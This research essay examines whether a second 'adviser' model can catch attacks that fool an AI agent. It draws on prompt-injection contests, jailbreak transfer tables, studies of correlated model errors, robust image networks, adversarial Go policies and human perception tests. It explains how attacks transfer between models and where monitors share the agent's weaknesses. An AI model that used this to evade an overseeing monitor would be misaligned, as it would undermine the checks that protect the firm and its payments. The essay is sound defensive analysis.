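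The safest pairing has the weakest agent, Qwen3 VL, with Opus 4.5 as its adviser. Simple attacks were enough to fool Qwen3 VL, and those attacks rarely worked on Opus 4.5. But the pairing is only this safe if the attacker doesn't know about the adviser. An attacker who targeted Opus 4.5 would fool it in about 50 of every 10,000 attempts, and 44 to 81 percent of those attacks would also work on Qwen3 VL. Both models would then fail in 22 to 41 of every 10,000 attempts, the same as when Opus 4.5 is the agent, because Qwen3 VL would add little protection beyond what the adviser provides.

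In the third row, a robust agent consults a weaker adviser. The adviser would stop between a fifth and just over half of the attacks that fooled the agent, so it helps, but much less than the robust adviser in the first row. It is also not clearly better than a second copy of Opus 4.5, which also resists some of the attacks that worked the first time.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 at least 12 percent of the time, more often than attacks from any other model. The Claude family may share a weakness, but Sonnet 4.5 was also very robust, so the attacks that beat it may have been better. Attacks that had beaten Claude Haiku 4.5, which is in the same family but somewhat easier to fool, worked on Opus 4.5 no more than 10 percent of the time, so belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee a high transfer rate.

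### Why an attack can fail on the model it has already beaten

Many attacks failed when the researchers replayed them on the same, unchanged model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an attack has some chance of working each time, and a single success is weak evidence of how high that chance is. In some scenarios another language model made up the results of the agent's tool calls, which would add more variation.

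The collection also includes unreliable attacks that happened to work once, along with reliable ones, because entrants could try an attack, see what the agent did and submit it for judging only if it looked successful. Suppose entrants try 1,000 attacks, of which 900 work 5 percent of the time and 100 work 80 percent of the time. On the first try, about 45 of the unreliable attacks and 80 of the reliable ones succeed. If we replay those 125, about 66 succeed again, or 53 percent.

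Let p be an attack's chance of fooling the agent and q its chance of fooling the adviser, and let E stand for the average over all the attacks that people try. If the two models' random choices are independent, then

replay rate on the agent's own model = E[p²] / E[p]

transfer rate to the adviser = E[p × q] / E[p]

The second expression equals the adviser's average failure rate, E[q], only if the attacks that work best on the agent are no better than average against the adviser. For a second copy given the same job, q equals p, and the two expressions are equal.

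A copy can therefore catch some attacks by chance. In the example, it would stop 47 percent of the attacks that fooled the agent, but most of those would be attacks that rarely work. It would let through 80 percent of the reliable ones. An attacker who can test attacks beforehand will discard the unreliable ones, which removes most of the copy's benefit.

The same reasoning applies to every transfer rate in the contest. A rate of 44 percent looks less reassuring when the original model might resist nearly half of the same attacks on a second attempt. The researchers ran each attack only once per model, so they could not tell whether an attack failed by chance or because the model reliably resists it. Running each attack ten or twenty times would distinguish the two.

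### What the contests did not measure

Entrants could switch freely between models, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have adapted ideas that worked on one model for use on another, which would inflate the measured transfer rates. This could also exaggerate the asymmetry. If someone beat GPT-5 and then reworked the attack until it beat Opus 4.5, the Opus collection would gain an attack that was already likely to work on GPT-5. Hiding the models' names limited deliberate targeting but didn't prevent reuse. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so the results largely reflect the habits of a few skilled people.

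Most of the models ran without reasoning, meaning that they didn't work through the problem in writing before acting. In the replays, reasoning helped Kimi K2 a little, but it doesn't always help. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026 with its extra safeguards switched off, reasoning cut the success rate of attacks from 17.4 to 7 percent in programming tasks but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in web browsing. So a developer who runs the adviser with reasoning can't assume that attacks will transfer to it less often than they did in the contest.

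The organisers also asked companies to turn off any separate filters around their models, so the results describe the models alone.

The second model never acted as an adviser in these tests, which is the biggest gap in applying them to the invoice case. It received the same task and planted text as the first model, and the researchers recorded whether it took the same harmful action. A model may be harder to fool when it judges a payment than when it makes one, or easier to fool if the agent's notes describe the invoice as legitimate, so the transfer rates could overstate or understate how often an adviser would fail.

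### The same pattern in jailbreaks

In May 2026, *ContextualJailbreak* reported replays on more recent models. The researchers took 40 conversational jailbreaks that had drawn fully harmful answers from gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, and sent them unchanged to five commercial ones. They counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5:

| Target model | Successes out of 40 | Success rate | Answers scoring 5 |
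|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 90% | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 70% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 70% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15% | 2 |

The attacks worked equally well on GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as the source model, and on Gemini 3 Flash, which does not. A shared developer is therefore not needed to explain the GPT-5 result. The two Claude models refused 26 and 25 of the 40 attacks outright. With so few attacks, the true success rate on Opus 4.7 could be anywhere from about 9 to 32 percent, but the gap between the Claude models and the other three is too wide to be chance.

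The researchers also exchanged attacks among four open models and noticed that size did not predict the results well. Attacks on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters worked only 8 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20B, a much smaller model. Robustness predicts them better. If we rank the four by how often they gave in to all the kinds of attack in the research, every one of the six pairs shows more transfer from the harder model to the easier one:

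| Harder model | Easier model | Harder to easier | Easier to harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 72% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3 8B | 70% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3 8B | 82% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 8B | 92% | 64% |

These attacks were jailbreaks, so they show only that the pattern isn't limited to planted instructions or to one group of entrants. An automated search produced them, so no human entrant was reusing ideas from one model on the next. Such reuse is therefore less likely to explain the whole asymmetry in the contests.

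### How far apart the leading models are now

By July 2026, Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases on the test built from the spring 2025 contest, and Anthropic had stopped reporting it. Its replacement comes from a follow-up to the second contest, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they transferred well between models. The figures below are the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries:

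| Model | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Newer models resist most replayed attacks, but success rates still vary widely between models. On a single try, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

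If Opus 5 advised GPT-5.6 Sol and failed no more often as an adviser than as an agent, it would miss at most about 6 percent of the attacks that fooled Sol. Sol fails often enough that, as the adviser, it could miss every attack that fooled Opus 5, and the asymmetry in the contests suggests it would miss many of them.

Anthropic was comparing its own models with its competitors', and the test conditions differed. It tested Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. That difference would tend to favour the competitors. Anthropic also says its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest, because that model was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks.

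Other developers' figures don't supply the missing data, because they measure different things. VentureBeat points out that Meta's published results are for a separate set of protective filters and give little information about the model behind them. The filters cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo test from 17.6 to 1.75 percent.

The ranking is also becoming outdated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on September 1, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Google's models may have improved the most. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in making its test look hard, but if the claim is right, other benchmarks can no longer measure how robust that model is.

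Even a current ranking might not hold for the task a firm has in mind. In the July test, Mythos 5 was more than twice as hard to beat as Sonnet 5. But when professional testers attacked the same models in a web browser, with the extra safeguards off, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.9 percent against Sonnet 5. A firm that used the July test to choose an adviser for a browsing agent would have picked Mythos 5, which the browser attacks fooled about thirty times as often.

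## Whether stronger or more different models share fewer weaknesses

Better models are more alike in their ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to exam questions, and most of the evidence on how alike models are concerns mistakes of this kind. Shared weaknesses may therefore not fade as models improve. A firm might instead try to find an adviser as unlike the agent as possible.

### Ordinary mistakes

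Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a multiple-choice test, observed agreement is how often the two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is how often they would do so if their mistakes were unrelated. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, then

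chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.) Here are two imaginary pairs, each tested on 100 questions with four options:

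| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets right | 80 | 95 |
| Both right | 70 | 92 |
| Both wrong, same option | 8 | 1 |
| Both wrong, different options | 2 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 78% | 93% |
| Chance agreement | 65.3% | 90.3% |
| κ | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The stronger pair agrees more often, but its models share a smaller fraction of their mistakes. The second model repeats 1 of the first model's 5 mistakes, compared with 8 of 20 in the weaker pair.

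Real models show the opposite trend. Goel and colleagues took 130 models from a public leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both tests they used, κ rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise. It was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a firm would use. Preliminary results also suggested that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, may not be different enough to help.

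In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using over 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice.

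Choosing another company's model made little difference on Helm, where having the same developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the other leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared base architecture each added about 7 points, and the same difference in accuracy added about 5. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

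Shared mistakes also affect models that check other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen scored 41 percent and the Llama 51. This happens because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. An adviser that checks the agent's reasoning against its own would have this problem even without an attack.

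Models also make similar errors outside exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research had found a usual correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters removes about 53 percent of the variance in the error if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only about 15 percent if the correlation is 0.77.

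Some of the agreement in the exam results may come from faulty exam questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked for questions that all or nearly all of 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models had chosen the same "wrong" option, and the test was at fault. Faulty questions make up a larger share of a good model's recorded mistakes than of a poor one's, so they could explain part of the trend that Goel's and Kim's teams found.

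Models can also make joint mistakes less often even as their mistakes become more similar. Suppose an agent is wrong 10 percent of the time and its adviser repeats 30 percent of those mistakes, so both are wrong 3 percent of the time. A better agent is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but its better adviser repeats 60 percent of those mistakes, so both are wrong 1.2 percent of the time. The better pair is safer, but its adviser catches only 40 percent of the agent's mistakes, compared with 70 percent for the first pair.

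### Why attacks may not follow the same pattern

Models miss the leaderboard questions because the fact is obscure or the reasoning is long, and such difficulties tend to affect every model. Those questions weren't written to fool a particular model, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that make a model fail, including ones that would never turn up in ordinary use. Two models could make the same mistakes with smudged invoices but react differently to hidden instructions, perhaps because only one developer had trained its model to ignore them. Conversely, two models that misread different invoices might both accept any message whose sender claims to be the finance director.

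There are hints both for and against the idea that models which make the same ordinary mistakes also fall for the same attacks. Among agents, capability is only loosely linked to robustness, so the trend in ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to which attacks will succeed. But Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred more predictably between models with similar representations, especially among larger language models. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations may also explain why models make the same ordinary mistakes. If similar representations cause both kinds of shared failure, the two should increase together.

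No study has yet measured how often the same pairs of models fail together on ordinary inputs and on adversarial ones. The leaderboard research covers only ordinary answers, and the agent contests replayed attacks on a different set of models. A study could give each pair malicious invoices and honest ones that are naturally difficult, such as duplicate bills or invoices with unclear totals. It would run every invoice several times and calculate how often the second model fails when the first does, separately for the two kinds of invoice. If pairs with higher rates on honest invoices also had higher rates on malicious ones, a developer could choose an adviser using cheap, harmless tests. Otherwise, the developer would have to test each pair with attacks.

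### Image networks trained to resist attacks

Older research on image classifiers measured what happens to transfer when networks become more robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed a form of adversarial training. Each time the network sees a training image x with label y, an attack first looks for the most damaging permitted change δ, and the network then learns from the altered image. Training therefore looks for the weights θ that minimise

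E[ max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where J is the loss and E is the average over training images.

They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Ilyas and colleagues later used, and tested attacks made on one network (the source) against another (the target). These are the results for their wider networks. Sources and targets with the same training were separate networks with different random starting points.

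| Source of the attack | Target | Target's accuracy on unaltered images | Target's accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Ordinary network | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 64.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network | 95.2% | 79.7% |

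Adversarial training greatly reduced the number of attacks that worked on both networks. In the second row, the attack ruined the ordinary network's accuracy but lowered the robust network's by only 1.3 percentage points. This pairing resembles the safest one in the agent contests, in which a robust model advises a weak one.

The third row is less reassuring, because most of the damage from attacks on one robust network carried over to another. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust network directly, its accuracy fell by about 37 points. When they used attacks made on another robust network, it fell by 23 points. Robust networks may fail together less often in total, yet still be poor at catching each other's failures.

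Robust networks also seem to share weaknesses that ordinary networks lack. Attacks made on one robust network reduce another's accuracy more than they reduce an ordinary network's, even though the ordinary network is far easier to fool directly. Ilyas and colleagues' theory may explain this. If adversarial training makes networks stop using fragile features, fewer features remain, so separately trained networks are more likely to depend on the same ones.

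Mądry and colleagues also concluded that attacks transfer less between larger networks, but their results with this attack only weakly support that. Transferred attacks lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, from 79.4 to 57.7 percent, between two adversarially trained networks of the smaller size, and by 23.1 points between two wide ones. The wide networks did better under attack because they were more accurate to begin with. Size didn't help ordinary networks either. Under attacks transferred from a network of the same size, the smaller ones were 6.6 percent accurate and the wide ones were 0 percent accurate.

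The researchers used the same basic architecture for these networks because they expected attacks to transfer most between similar models. The experiments therefore don't show how far robust networks with quite different designs share weaknesses.

### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of whether great skill removes shared weaknesses, because they are far better than any person and several teams have trained them separately. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, and they search through possible continuations before each move.

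Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97 percent of games but lost to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

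Without further training, the same opponent then won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the opponent loses to amateurs and should almost never beat either program, so even a few wins point to a shared weakness. The opponent was also at a disadvantage because it planned its moves as if it were still playing KataGo.

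The strategy transferred to other Go programs much better when a person used it. A Go expert on the research team studied the opponent's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo and at least two more programs. Wallace and colleagues' attacking model likewise did better against a new target when it applied its skill than when its old attacks were replayed.

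KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against retrained versions of KataGo, it won 47 percent of games with a slight variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to remove the weakness. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest opponent, then trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had already met. But the last opponent, which had used about a quarter as much computing, still won 42 percent of games, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move.

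Later opponents could usually still beat earlier versions of KataGo, while later versions of KataGo beat earlier opponents. The same was true in the agent contests.

Tseng and colleagues also changed the architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players. It had the same weakness:

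| Program | Games lost to the original opponent | Games lost to an opponent trained further |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 version | 97% | Not tested |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% | Not tested |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | Not tested |
| KataGo, retrained version from May 2023 | 0% (50 games) | 47% |
| Transformer program | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs did different amounts of searching in these tests, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the gap between the two columns is too large to result from this. Replaying only the original attack would have made the retrained KataGo and the transformer program look almost safe.

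Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the programs share the weakness because they all learned by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces a strategy it would never play. This explanation is unproven, and a much larger transformer might do better. If the explanation is correct, an adviser with a different architecture from another company could share the agent's weaknesses because both companies used similar training methods.

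The low win rates in the middle of the table may also understate how often one program would fail as another's adviser. To lose, Leela Zero had to form the ring itself. An adviser would be given a position where the agent had already formed it, and would only have to judge whether the ring was safe. The transformer program misjudged such positions even on a small board. Neither team had one program check another's moves, which would have matched the invoice case more closely.

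Tseng and colleagues say that a person who understands the ring trick can easily teach a novice to defend against it. A novice would give bad advice on most Go positions, but might catch this mistake when a second superhuman program would not.

### A person as the adviser

A human adviser differs from a language model about as much as any adviser could. The best-controlled evidence on whether people and machines share weaknesses again comes from altered images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten image networks at once. They added a layer to the networks that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, since people cannot respond to detail they cannot see. They then showed 38 people the pictures, each for about a fifteenth of a second.

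The viewers had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of visual noise the same but removed nearly all of the alteration's effect on the networks. When tested on networks that the researchers had not used to make them, the upright alterations succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time.

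The alterations affected people too. Each person did one or more of three tasks (telling cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage), which gave 91 sets of results. In 61 of them, the person was less accurate with the upright alteration than with the inverted one. In another test, neither answer was correct, and viewers leaned towards the one the alteration favoured, which blurring or clutter alone would not have caused. However, people who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled.

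In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that altering briefly viewed images raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the inverted controls, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The design and participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues, so this is probably a new analysis of the same data rather than a replication.

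They also ran three new experiments with nearly 400 people in each and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture, each altered differently, and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. For instance, they might choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Guessing would match the alteration half the time. On average, participants' choices matched it 3 to 5 percentage points above that rate in one experiment and 5 to 7 points above it in the other two.

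The effect on people was reliable but much smaller than on machines. In one experiment, the faintest alteration changed each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255, and people chose the version it favoured 52 percent of the time. A network not used to make the alteration chose that version 85.3 percent of the time. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the strongest alterations used in these experiments.

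Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that its participants could often anticipate the label a machine would give, even for pictures that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. When its experimenters controlled the choice of pictures and possible answers, agreement fell to near chance. Anticipating a machine's mistake is also different from making it, since a person can guess that a machine will label static as a cat without believing that a cat is there.

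If an attacker altered the pixels of a scanned invoice, a person with time to look would probably read it correctly even if the agent did not. The experiments provide much less evidence about attacks that use words, such as a convincing story about an overdue bill.

A person can also make mistakes that are nearly independent of a model's and still make too many, as human reviewers did when Anthropic compared them with Claude Code's classifier. If a firm asks someone to approve every payment, that person may not share the agent's weaknesses but may stop reading the invoices.
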